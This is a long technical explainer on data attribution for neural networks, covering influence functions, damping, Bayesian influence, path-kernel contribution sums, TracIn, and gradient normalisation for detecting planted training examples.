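| Enron (spam) | 3,294 | 4,137 | 96.1% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 512 | 40,000 | 87.7% |

On the first five datasets, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training set, choosing examples at random or by similarity, and refitted the model each time. They compared predicted and actual changes in test predictions, test loss and loss on the original training set. The rescaled predictions were close to the actual changes in nearly every case, while ordinary influence functions usually predicted changes that were too small. On the film reviews, the two methods agreed when examples far outnumbered features and diverged as the number of examples was reduced. On the dogs and fish, ordinary influence functions became accurate only under strong regularisation.

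When all examples have similar leverage, influence functions may underestimate effects but still rank them correctly, because the correction multiplies every score by the same number. This common argument for influence functions failed for cats and dogs, where the ordinary estimates put some sets of examples in the wrong order and the rescaled ones did not. In another test, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set and predicted how removing it would change the output for that image. The rescaled estimates were again much more accurate, although Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect them to be a secure general defence against planted data.

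Adding up corrected estimates ignores how the removed examples interact. In the two-point example with λ = 0.01, the corrected effects are −0.986 and +0.400, which sum to −0.586, but removing both examples changes the prediction by −0.392, from 0.392 to zero. The ordinary estimates sum to −0.008, which is much further off.

Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the gap between their method and the full Newton step grows no faster than the square of the number of examples removed, if the examples' gradients are nearly perpendicular. For least squares on n random Gaussian examples with d features, they calculate that the method works when the number removed is well below n/√d. For the dimensions of the Enron dataset, that limit is about 72 examples, ignoring constants. An earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions requires removing fewer than n/d² examples, which is less than one for Enron.

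These results are strong evidence that leverage causes the underestimates in regularised linear classifiers with many features. However, only one of the six datasets has more features than examples, and Rubinstein and Hopkins did not test deep networks. The method also still requires inverting the Hessian, which is difficult for very large models.

### What damping changes

Engineers usually deal with a singular Hessian by adding a damping constant μ to its diagonal. Along a direction with curvature κ, the influence function then divides by κ + μ instead of κ. With μ = 0.01, damping barely changes the contribution of a direction with curvature 1, but it shrinks the contribution of a direction with curvature 0.0001 by a factor of 101.

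A training penalty and damping put the same term into the matrix, but only the penalty changes the trained network. It leaves residuals that contain information about the leave-one-out residuals. Damping is added after training, so if the network fits a label exactly, the residual stays zero. The damped estimate is a finite label weight times that residual, so it is also zero, and dividing it by one minus a damped leverage still gives zero.

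Damping also changes what the influence estimate measures. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) shows that damping is equivalent to adding (μ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² to the loss, where θˢ is the trained parameter vector. The estimate therefore describes the effect of continuing to train from θˢ without one example, with a penalty for moving away from θˢ. Retraining starts from the initial parameters and has no such penalty. In the unpenalised two-point example, this difference accounts for the entire removal effect, because further training without the first example leaves the prediction unchanged.

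### The dispute over fragility

Koh and Liang's 2017 paper *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* brought influence functions into deep learning and already used damping. In 2021, Basu, Pope and Feizi's *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* compared the estimates with the results of retraining and found that the two often disagreed. According to Bae and colleagues, Basu's team reported that the estimates' accuracy depended heavily on network width and depth, weight decay, the test input and the method for inverting the Hessian. The estimates were worse in deep networks and in networks trained without weight decay.

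Zhang and Zhang offered their lower bound as an explanation for the role of regularisation. Bae and colleagues agreed that influence functions often fail to predict retraining, but disputed that this makes them erroneous. They divided the disagreement into five parts:

- the difference between retraining from the initial parameters and from the trained ones
- the effect of the penalty that damping implies
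- the effect of extra training on a network that had not converged
- the error from replacing a curved response with a straight line
- the error from solving the linear system approximately

They measured each part by removing 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, from the training sets of models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer language model. All five parts were small in logistic regression. In the neural networks, the first three were larger than the last two.

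They then defined a target that leaves out the first three differences, the proximal Bregman response function. It replaces each training label with the trained network's own output, so that the trained parameters are optimal by construction, and then subtracts the loss of the example in question. For squared loss, scaled to the total over the training set, it minimises

Σⱼ ½(f(xⱼ; θ) − f(xⱼ; θˢ))² − ½(f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)² + (μ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

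For other losses, a Bregman divergence replaces the squared difference in the sum. This divergence is the gap between the loss at the new output and a linear extrapolation of the loss from the old output. The table shows how well influence estimates of the change in test loss on MNIST correlated with retraining and with the new target.

| Network | Pearson: retrained from initial parameters | Pearson: retrained from trained parameters | Pearson: proximal Bregman response | Spearman: retrained from initial parameters | Spearman: retrained from trained parameters | Spearman: proximal Bregman response |
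|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

If each correlation rests on 20 removals, chance could produce many of the correlations with retraining, so they show little more than that there is no strong positive relation. The influence estimates match the new target much more closely, though the ranking for LeNet is only moderately good. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the usual one. They argue that the estimates are still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples, and that for a network stopped early they may be more useful than retraining,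 which mixes the effects of removal and further training.

The argument gives little help when the fit is exact. For any network with squared loss, if the trained output at xᵢ equals yᵢ, example i's term in the sum cancels the loss that the formula subtracts. The remaining terms reach their minimum of zero at the trained parameters, so the response to removing the example is zero. The influence function then matches its target, but both are zero even for examples whose actual removal effects are −1.0 and +0.4.

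Later work has mostly kept the damped formula and accepted the new interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) cites four earlier papers that found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks, and adopts the proximal Bregman response function as its target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice and presents the same function as a classical remedy. *Steering by Influence* (2026) calls the damped Gauss-Newton formula the exact influence for this target. That is correct for an infinitesimal change in a training example's weight, but estimating the effect of removing the example completely still requires a linear approximation.

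That approximation deserves more attention than the 2022 results suggest. Rubinstein and Hopkins found large underestimates in regularised logistic regression, which has a unique minimum, so non-convexity cannot be the cause. Damping may partly explain the low error that Bae and colleagues measured. They added 0.001 to the Hessian of an average loss, which for 6,000 MNIST images is the same as adding 6 to the Hessian of the total loss. Before reusing a damping value from a paper, it helps to check which of the two losses it refers to.

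### Choosing the damping without retraining

Choosing the damping by comparing linear datamodelling scores requires the retraining that influence functions are meant to avoid. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used 50 retrained models for each score and found that, in one case, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score of influence functions. The best settings differed between datasets and models, so a value from the literature may not transfer.

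The damping also interacts with random projection, which some methods use to shorten gradients. TRAK's scores had seemed to get worse when the projection kept more dimensions, even though more dimensions preserve more information. Wang and colleagues found that larger projections needed more damping and gave better scores once the damping was tuned.

Their method for choosing μ uses only the trained model. Let g be the gradient of the output for a test input and F the empirical Fisher matrix, here averaged over the training examples. For k = 1, 2 and 3, the engineer computes

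tₖ = gᵀ(F + μI)⁻ᵏ F g

and then the indicator

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃)

The indicator ξ always lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when μ is much larger than the eigenvalues of F, and it falls when a few very small eigenvalues dominate the inverse. The engineer averages ξ over some test inputs for each candidate μ and picks the μ whose average is closest to 0.5. This threshold comes from experiments rather than the theory, and 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

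Wang and colleagues tested the rule in six settings, from logistic regression on MNIST to a network that generates music. The damping it selected generally gave much better scores than no damping and was often close to the best value. The rule also worked for TRAK. They also tried a simpler rule that sets μ to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues of F, but no percentile they tried worked consistently.

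Near interpolation, the damping rule needs care because the empirical Fisher shrinks with the residuals. Under squared loss, residuals 10 times smaller make its eigenvalues about 100 times smaller. A damping value chosen at an early checkpoint can therefore be far larger than the eigenvalues at a later one, so the engineer should repeat the selection for every checkpoint. The rule also selects for a rank-based score, so it cannot restore the size of effects that have shrunk towards zero.

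Wang and colleagues found that scores could get worse as training continued. Of the checkpoints they tried for their MNIST network, the one after only 5 epochs gave the best scores. They did not establish the cause. Shrinking residuals are a plausible contributor, but the experiment did not isolate their effect.

### Bayesian influence functions

Another way to avoid inverting a singular Hessian is to study many parameter vectors near the trained one. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, define a probability distribution that favours parameters with low training loss close to θˢ:

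p(θ) ∝ exp(−Σⱼ ℓⱼ(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²)

They then ask how the average of some quantity φ, such as the loss on a test input, would change if example i had slightly more weight. Extra weight makes parameters with a high loss on example i less likely. If φ also tends to be high at those parameters, its average falls. The exact result is

Bayesian influence = −Cov(ℓᵢ(θ), φ(θ))

where the covariance is over parameters drawn from p. (The approach is a special case of distributional attribution, which compares distributions of trained models.) If the distribution is roughly Gaussian, the leading term of this covariance is the ordinary influence function with damping γ. The next term depends on the second derivatives of ℓᵢ and φ, which the ordinary formula omits.

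At an exact fit, the leading term is zero but the next one need not be, so the method can give non-zero scores where influence functions cannot. However, those scores can have the wrong sign. In a linear model with squared loss, the Bayesian influence of example i on the test loss is −½wᵢ(x)², where wᵢ(x) is the label weight with penalty γ. With γ = 0.01, the values for the unpenalised two-point example are −0.218 and −0.036. Both are negative, so both examples appear to reduce the test loss whatever the test label is. But if the test label is 1, removing the second example improves the prediction from 0.4 to 0.8, so that example is harmful. If φ is the output instead of the loss, both scores are zero. Deep networks are not linear and may behave differently, but it is not safe to assume that the method recovers the direction of an effect at an exact fit.

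Kreer and colleagues estimate the covariance by starting at θˢ and taking noisy gradient steps with a pull back towards it, recording the losses on the training and test examples at each step. They retrained a small residual network on subsets of CIFAR-10 to compare the method with EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC that estimates the curvature more accurately. The two had similar linear datamodelling scores, and both beat TRAK and the plain inner product of loss gradients. The Bayesian method was slightly ahead on smaller training sets and slightly behind on larger ones, where the difference was within the margin of error.

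EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method on this network of roughly 2 million parameters. In a separate comparison with 400 training sequences and 18 test prompts, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster on the largest language models because it does not have to fit a curvature matrix first. That comparison did not measure accuracy. When Kreer and colleagues measured accuracy on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, EK-FAC was more accurate, which they attribute to the difficulty of drawing good samples for the Bayesian method. The Bayesian method also does not remove the problem of choosing a damping value, because its distribution is defined using γ and a temperature, and there is no established way to choose them.

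The Bayesian method does not require a converged network, so engineers can apply it at any checkpoint. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used it to follow a small linear network that first learned to tell animals from plants and then mammals from birds. The training example "dog" at first helped the network learn "sparrow" and later hindered it. They saw a similar pattern when they retrained the network without "dog" and compared losses at each step. When they left examples out for only a short stretch of training, the loss changed most if that stretch coincided with the peak in estimated influence.

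## Adding up contributions over the training path

Influence functions fail when a network fits its training data almost exactly, because they use the final residuals, which are almost zero. The residuals were larger earlier in training, and they helped determine how far each example moved the parameters. An engineer who saved copies of the network during training can estimate how much each example changed a prediction at each stage and add up the changes. The total can be large even if the example's final residual is zero.

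### Domingos's formula

Suppose gradient descent minimises the total loss in steps of size η. We can measure progress by training time t, the step size multiplied by the number of steps, so 500 steps of size 0.01 take the network to t = 5. As η approaches zero, the parameters follow a smooth path, known as gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) ∇f(xᵢ; θ)

Here ℓ′ᵢ(t) is the slope of the loss at example i at time t. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at a rate equal to its own gradient times dθ/dt. The products of output gradients are values of the gradient kernel, so

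df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ)

where Kₜ is the kernel at the parameters reached at time t. Integrating from the start of training to time T gives

f(x; θ_T) = f(x; θ₀) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived this formula, in which the final output is the initial output plus one contribution from each training example. The derivation requires a differentiable model and loss, but the network does not have to be wide, keep a fixed kernel or reach a minimum. With random batches, an example contributes only at steps whose batch includes it. A penalty on the parameters adds a term that does not belong to any example.

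Under squared loss, the slope is the residual. If an example's residual starts at −1 and decays as e^(−t), it is only −0.00005 at t = 10, but its integral is almost exactly −1. If the kernel value between the example and a test input stays at 0.8, the example has raised the test output by 0.8. The small final residual means only that this contribution has stopped growing.

### What the integrated residuals contain

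If the kernel is fixed, the integrated residuals equal the coefficients of the minimum-norm solution. Let r(t) be the vector of training residuals. Under squared loss, the training outputs change at the rate −Kr(t), and integrating gives

f_T(X) − f₀(X) = −K ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt

When the network eventually fits every label, the left side becomes y − f₀(X). If K has an inverse, then

−∫₀^∞ r(t) dt = K⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

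In the two-point example with labels 1 and −1, the integrals are 2 and −2, which match the coefficients found earlier. For a linear model, the result also holds with finite steps if training converges, because the integral becomes a sum over steps of the residual times the step size.

The component of the residuals along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue κ decays as e^(−κt), so late in training the residuals consist mostly of the components with small κ, which are slow to fit. Over all of training, each component adds its initial size divided by κ to the coefficients.

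Suppose the near-duplicate examples from earlier, for which K has eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01, have labels 1 and 0.8, and the outputs start at zero. The average label, 0.9, lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.99, and the difference between the labels, 0.2, lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01.

| Training time | Residuals | Integrated residuals, sign reversed | Prediction at the test input |
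|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, −0.8 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.095, +0.095 | 0.94, −0.04 | 0.55 |
| 100 | −0.037, +0.037 | 6.77, −5.87 | 1.13 |
| Limit | 0, 0 | 10.45, −9.55 | 1.50 |

By t = 5 the network has learned the average label, so the residuals reflect almost entirely the difference between the two labels. On their own, these residuals would look like two equal and opposite errors, although the labels are 1 and 0.8.

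The table also shows that almost two-thirds of the final prediction develops after t = 5, when both outputs are already within 0.1 of their labels. The later part of training therefore cannot be ignored. Small residuals can add up to a large contribution if they last long enough, though their effect depends on the test input. If the test input had a kernel value of 0.55 with both examples, instead of 0.6 and 0.5, the difference between the labels would have no effect on the prediction.

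### The dispute over kernel machines

A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with stored training examples and adding up the results with fixed coefficients. To put his formula in this form, Domingos defines the path kernel, which is the gradient kernel accumulated over training:

P(x, xᵢ) = ∫₀ᵀ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

He then writes each contribution as aᵢ(x)P(x, xᵢ), where aᵢ(x) is the average of −ℓ′ᵢ(t) over training, weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ). He concludes that deep networks are approximately kernel machines and that this casts doubt on the common view that they work by discovering new representations of the data.

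However, the coefficients depend on the test input, as Domingos acknowledges. Suppose the loss at a training example has a slope of −1 in the first half of training and −0.1 in the second. The example's coefficient is then 1 for a test input whose kernel value with the example is large only in the first half, and 0.1 if the kernel value is large only in the second. If the kernel value changes sign during training, the path kernel can be zero even when the example's contribution is not, which leaves the coefficient undefined.

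In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) define a kernel machine more strictly. Its coefficients cannot depend on the test input, and its kernel must be symmetric and positive semi-definite. They argue that, by this definition, the earlier result describes an ensemble of kernel machines, one for each training step. They claim that classifiers trained with cross-entropy can be reduced to a single kernel machine because the slope of the loss stays constant throughout training.

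That claim depends on treating log-probabilities as the network's outputs. For a two-class example with label 1, logit z and predicted probability p, the loss gradient splits differently for each choice of output:

| Output | Slope of the loss | Output gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Probability p | −1/p | p(1 − p)∇z |
| Log-probability ln p | −1 | (1 − p)∇z |
| Logit z | −(1 − p) | ∇z |

The product is −(1 − p)∇z in every row. Taking the log-probability as the output makes the slope constant, but it moves the factor 1 − p into the kernel, and this factor shrinks as the fit improves. The kernel then depends on how well the network fitted each example at each step, so it is not a measure of similarity chosen before training.

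The gradient kernel of the logits can also change greatly during training. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) computed normalised gradient kernels for 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The similarities were mixed across classes before training, but afterwards they were high within classes and close to zero between them. A kernel machine built on these values compares inputs using a similarity the network has learned, which weakens Domingos's argument against learned representations.

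Attribution does not require settling this dispute. Once the engineer has chosen which test output to explain, an example's contribution is the whole integral, which is the same however one splits the loss gradient into a slope and a kernel.

### Exact sums for finite steps

Real training moves in finite steps, and the output gradient at the test input can change within a step. Bell and colleagues account for this exactly. A step of gradient descent moves the parameters in a straight line from θₛ to θₛ₊₁. The training gradients that determine the step stay fixed at their values at θₛ, while the test gradient varies along the line. If ḡₛ(x) is the average test gradient along the line, then

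f(x; θₛ₊₁) − f(x; θₛ) = −η Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θₛ) · ḡₛ(x)

Summing this over all steps gives the exact change in the output for any step size. In practice, the engineer estimates ḡₛ(x) by computing the test gradient at several points along the line. The older path kernel formula, applied to real steps, uses only the test gradient at θₛ.

Bell and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer on synthetic data with three classes. With 100 points per step, the sum reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. For a convolutional network on MNIST, one point per step gave a poor match, and they used 200 to get an accurate match. The error from using a single point is at most proportional to the step size, so it should be smaller with a lower learning rate.

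Most networks today are trained with optimisers that take more complicated steps. AdamW, for example, keeps a running average of past gradients, divides each entry by the square root of a running average of that entry's squared gradients, and separately shrinks the parameters. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends the exact sum to AdamW. It counts an example's past gradients in later steps, weighted as in the running average, and divides each entry by the same number as the real step does. It accounts for the shrinking with a separate term that no example contributes to.

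They tested the formula on three models by comparing its predicted classes with those of the trained network.

| Model | Task | Agreement with 10 points per step | Agreement with 100 points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Two CIFAR-10 classes | 99.7% | 100% |
| Transformer | Addition modulo 113 | 74.8% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | MNIST | 99.8% | 100% |

The number of points needed clearly depends on the model, so it is worth checking the reconstruction before using the scores.

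Contributions can add up to the exact total even when the division of credit is incomplete or not unique. In AdamW, an example's gradients also affect the running average of squared gradients, which rescales the steps for all other examples. The formula treats this scaling as given, so it assigns the example no credit for changing it.

The exact sum also takes a lot of computation. A full table of contributions has one entry for every combination of training step, parameter, training example and output. For 10,000 steps of a network with 1.65 million parameters, 50,000 examples and ten outputs, that is about 8 × 10¹⁵ numbers. Eichin and colleagues reduce this by adding together entries they do not need separately and by skipping steps. On MNIST, they ranked steps by how much the held-out loss changed and could skip almost half of them while still reconstructing the predictions accurately.

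### Random batches and larger steps

The exact formulas describe a single training run. In a March 2026 paper, Guo and colleagues instead describe the average output over random choices of batches, starting from the same parameters. They approximate stochastic gradient descent by a continuous path with random noise and prove that Domingos's formula holds for this average, with an error proportional to the step size.

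Momentum adds a fading sum of past gradients to each step, so a residual can still affect the output after the step in which it occurred. The formula weights these delayed effects by an exponentially decaying factor. For Adam and RMSprop, the kernel scales the gradient entries much as the optimiser does. The error bound is again proportional to the step size for RMSprop, but to its square root for Adam, so a step size 100 times smaller reduces the bound for Adam only by a factor of 10.

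The proofs require smooth networks and losses, which excludes ReLU networks. For RMSprop and Adam, they also assume that the averaging constants change with the step size, although engineers usually keep them fixed. The error bounds apply to a fixed training time, so errors could be larger when training continues for a long time to reach a close fit. The March experiments mostly show how the gradient kernel changes, and those on MNIST and CIFAR-10 use ReLU networks, so they do not test the formulas directly.

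Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, published in June, add the next level of detail. For ordinary gradient descent, the leading correction to each contribution has the same form as Domingos's integral but replaces the gradient kernel with

(η/2) ∇f(x)ᵀ H ∇f(xᵢ)

where H is the Hessian of the training loss. In a direction with curvature h, the correction is ηh/2 times the original term. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, that is 5%. At ηh = 2, where gradient descent stops being stable on a quadratic loss, the correction is as large as the term it corrects, so the expansion is no longer useful.

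Random batches add another correction, which combines the curvature of the output at x with the variation between batch gradients. Smaller batches make it larger. It is zero for a model that is linear in its parameters, and it shrinks as a network approaches an exact fit because the individual loss gradients also shrink. The formula gives this correction as a single total, not as a sum over examples.

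To test the formulas, Guo and colleagues trained a small network with smooth tanh activations on 20 points of a one-dimensional curve. Under gradient descent, the error of Domingos's formula fell in proportion to the step size. With the curvature correction, the error fell in proportion to the square of the step size, both inside and outside the range of the training inputs. With random batches, the results were broadly consistent with the theory but varied between runs. This is good evidence for the formulas in small, smooth networks, but it does not show how large the corrections are in practical ones.

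### TracIn

Few engineers can store every training step. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, approximates the sum using saved checkpoints. For a test example with input x and label y, the score of training example i is

Σ_c η_c ∇ℓ(f(x; θ_c), y) · ∇ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ_c), yᵢ)

where θ_c contains the parameters at checkpoint c and η_c is the learning rate there. A gradient step on example i with this learning rate would lower the test loss by roughly the corresponding term. A positive score therefore means that the example helped the network fit the test label.

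To explain an output instead of a loss, the engineer replaces the test loss gradient with the output gradient and reverses the sign:

−Σ_c w_c ℓ′ᵢ K_c(x, xᵢ)

The weight w_c should reflect how much training each checkpoint represents. If training averages the loss over batches of B examples and a checkpoint stands for m epochs at learning rate η_c, the weight is mη_c/B. For example, 10 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 100 give a weight of 0.01. When checkpoints are evenly spaced, m and B only rescale every score by the same factor. When they are unevenly spaced, leaving out m gives too much weight to periods with closely spaced checkpoints.

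The table illustrates the choice of checkpoints using the near-duplicate examples. It gives their estimated contributions up to t = 5, with each checkpoint weighted by the training time it represents.

| Checkpoints at training time | First example | Second example | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every moment (exact) | +0.564 | −0.018 | 0.546 |
| 5 only | +0.285 | −0.238 | 0.048 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | +0.377 | −0.171 | 0.205 |
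| 0.1, 0.35, 0.75, 1.5 and 3.5 | +0.551 | −0.028 | 0.523 |

The first example contributed about 30 times as much as the second, but the last checkpoint alone makes them look almost equally important, with opposite effects. At an exact fit, the last checkpoint would give zero for both. Five evenly spaced checkpoints still miss most of the early learning, because the network fits the average label before t = 1. Placing most of the five checkpoints early gives a much better estimate.

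Engineers should therefore save checkpoints most often while the training loss is falling fastest. They should also save the starting parameters, and extra checkpoints whenever the learning rate changes sharply. Many training programs keep only the most recent checkpoints, so engineers have to set this up before training begins.

Checkpoints are still needed after training accuracy reaches 100%. In the modular addition experiment, Eichin and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training data long before it starts to predict new data correctly. Training accuracy was almost perfect by step 800, while test accuracy was still close to zero. Test accuracy reached 100% only at step 1,939, and the contributions from training gradients peaked near step 1,700. Checkpoints from the first 800 steps would have missed most of the period in which the network learned to generalise.

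The output version of the score allows a simple check on the choice of checkpoints, because the initial output plus all the contributions should be close to the final output. In the table, the sum of 0.205 for evenly spaced checkpoints shows that something is missing. A close match does not prove that each contribution is correct, because errors can cancel. A mismatch can also come from the steps themselves, since Bell and colleagues found errors on MNIST even when they used every step but only one test gradient for each. For a network trained with Adam, the gradient products should include the optimiser's scaling of each parameter. This requires saving Adam's running average of squared gradients, which doubles the size of a checkpoint.

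At four bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of the small Inception network described earlier takes only 6.6 megabytes of storage, while a checkpoint of a model with 1.7 billion parameters takes 6.8 gigabytes. Computing the scores requires a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint. With 50,000 examples and 10 checkpoints, that is 500,000 gradients, or about as much computation as 10 epochs of training.

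Saving these gradients to reuse with other test inputs can take far more space than saving the checkpoints. For the Inception network, the gradients of all 50,000 training images fill 330 gigabytes per checkpoint. Projecting them onto 10,240 random directions, as Engel and colleagues did for their kernel, reduces this to about 2 gigabytes but adds some error to the scores.

### What the sum cannot predict

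Contributions over the training path describe the training run that took place, but do not predict the result of training on different data, because removing an example also changes the residuals of the other examples at every later step.

When training on the near-duplicates continues to an exact fit, the first example contributes +6.27 to the prediction and the second −4.77, for a total of 1.50. A network trained only on the second example predicts +0.40, so removing the first changes the prediction by −1.10, less than a fifth of the size of its contribution. Subtracting the first contribution from the original prediction would instead give −4.77. This estimate is wrong because the second example's effect depends on the first. In the original run it offsets the first example's effect, but without the first it raises the prediction.

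The order of the training data can also change how much each example is counted as contributing. Suppose two training examples are identical and the network trains on them one at a time. If the first step fits the label exactly, the example used in that step gets the whole contribution and its copy gets none. Reversing the order would give the whole contribution to the other copy, although the final network would be the same. Removing either copy would not change the final prediction.

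In real networks, the order of the batches can also change the final prediction. Guo and colleagues trained a small classifier 20 times from the same starting parameters, changing only that order. The final logits varied most between runs with batches of four examples, and steadily less as the batches grew. An engineer who wants to explain a training procedure rather than one trained network should therefore average contributions over several runs.

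A more exact sum does not remove this limit. Eichin and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and MNIST whether the contributions they computed could predict the effects of changing the training data. The contributions did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, and none of the methods did well. To predict the effect of removing an example, a method also has to account for how each update changes later updates.

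## Attributing the predictions of confident classifiers

A classifier trained with cross-entropy never fits its labels exactly, because its loss keeps falling as the logits grow. Every training example therefore has a nonzero loss gradient, but the gradient can be thousands of times smaller for an easy example than for a difficult one. Some attribution methods rescale all gradients to the same length. This makes it easier to find groups of examples that contributed to a confident prediction, but it removes information about the size of their effects.

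### Gradient and curvature at high confidence

Let p be the probability that a two-class classifier assigns to a training example's label. The first derivative of the loss with respect to the logit has size 1 − p, and the second derivative is p(1 − p). As p approaches 1, both go to zero, but their ratio, 1/p, approaches 1. An influence function multiplies the loss gradient by the inverse of the total curvature, so the small factor 1 − p can cancel.

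Damping prevents this. The table assumes an output gradient of length 1 in a direction that no other example constrains.

| Label probability p | Slope 1 − p | Curvature p(1 − p) | Ratio without damping | Ratio with damping of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000999 | 1.00 | 0.091 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.0099 |

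The same damping value shrinks the scores of confident examples far more than those of uncertain ones. At p = 0.999, the damping is ten times as large as the curvature and divides the ratio by 11, while at p = 0.9 it lowers the ratio by only a tenth.

A model with one parameter θ, which is also its logit, shows how much this can matter. It is trained on one example, with label 1, using weight decay of strength 0.000145. Training ends at θ = 6.9, where p is 0.999. Without the example, only the weight decay is left, so θ stays at zero and the removal effect is −6.9.

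The undamped influence estimate is −0.87 and the leverage is 0.873. Dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage gives −6.9, which is correct. With damping of 0.01, the estimate is −0.090 and the leverage appears to be only 0.090. The same correction then gives −0.099, which is about 70 times too small in magnitude.

The factor 1 − p also does not cancel when examples with different probabilities have gradients in the same direction. In a nonlinear network, two examples can have the same output gradient but different logits. If one has p = 0.9 and the other p = 0.999, their total curvature is 0.091. The undamped ratio is 1.10 for the uncertain example and 0.011 for the confident one, so the confident example's score is 100 times lower.

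### The low-loss penalty

Gradient-based scores rank well-fitted examples as unimportant because the examples' loss gradients are small. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this pattern the low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They found it in influence functions, representer points and two versions of TracIn, all of which multiply an example's score by the slope of its loss.

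For a model with a single output, a lower loss always means a smaller slope if the loss is smooth, strictly convex, and either symmetric or always decreasing. The squared and logistic losses meet these conditions. With several classes, this can fail. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives the correct label of one example a probability of 0.5 and puts the rest on a single wrong class. For another example, it gives the correct label 0.45 and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. The first example has the lower loss, 0.69 against 0.80, but the longer slope vector, 0.71 against 0.58. The single-output result also doesn't cover the output gradient, whose length can differ between examples with the same loss.

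To test the effect on attribution, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to distinguish frogs from airplanes using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, plus 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled as airplanes. They chose frogs and airplanes because networks trained on the CIFAR-10 images alone misclassified 47.5% of the MNIST test images, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Networks trained with the zeros classified every test zero as an airplane, so the added images were clearly responsible for these predictions.

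In each of 30 trials, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained a ResNet9 from a new random start, picked a zero from the test set and ranked the training images by their attribution scores. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all 150 zeros rank above every other image and about 0.015 if the order is random.

None of the standard methods consistently put zeros among the top five images, and influence functions gave the highest scores to frogs. The networks had learned the zeros so well that the median loss on them was often several orders of magnitude below that on the ordinary images, both during and at the end of training. Methods that used checkpoints did better than those that used only the final parameters, because some checkpoints were saved before the network had learned the zeros.

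After Hammoudeh and Lowd divided each gradient by its length, the area under the curve rose by a factor of up to 25, and the top five images were consistently zeros. The area cannot exceed 1, so the method with the largest gain must have started at 0.04 or lower.

This is strong evidence that the low-loss penalty can hide a group of examples that determines a prediction, but weaker evidence that the individual scores are wrong. If an engineer removed one zero, the other 149 would probably still produce the same prediction, so a removal effect close to 0 may be correct for each of them. Detecting an attack, though, requires finding the group. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite research showing that networks often fit planted examples with especially high confidence, because the planted pattern is easy to learn.

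### Normalised TracIn

The best method in the test was a normalised version of TracIn that Hammoudeh and Lowd call gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS. It works as follows at each checkpoint:

1. Compute the loss gradient for the test input, using the trained network's final prediction as the label.
2. Compute the loss gradient for every training example.
3. Divide each gradient by its own length.
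4. Take the inner product of the test gradient with each training gradient, and multiply it by the learning rate.

The score of a training example is the sum of these products over all checkpoints. Each inner product is a cosine between −1 and 1. In a two-class classifier, the factor 1 − p cancels completely, leaving

± K(x, xᵢ) / √(K(x, x) K(xᵢ, xᵢ))

where K is the gradient kernel of the logit. The sign is positive if the training label matches the predicted label and negative otherwise.

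Suppose one training example has p = 0.6 and a cosine of 0.2 with the test input, and another has p = 0.999 and a cosine of 0.9. If all output gradients have length 1 and we leave out the factors common to both examples, plain TracIn scores them 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. GAS scores them 0.2 and 0.9, so it ranks the second example higher, while TracIn ranks the first higher.

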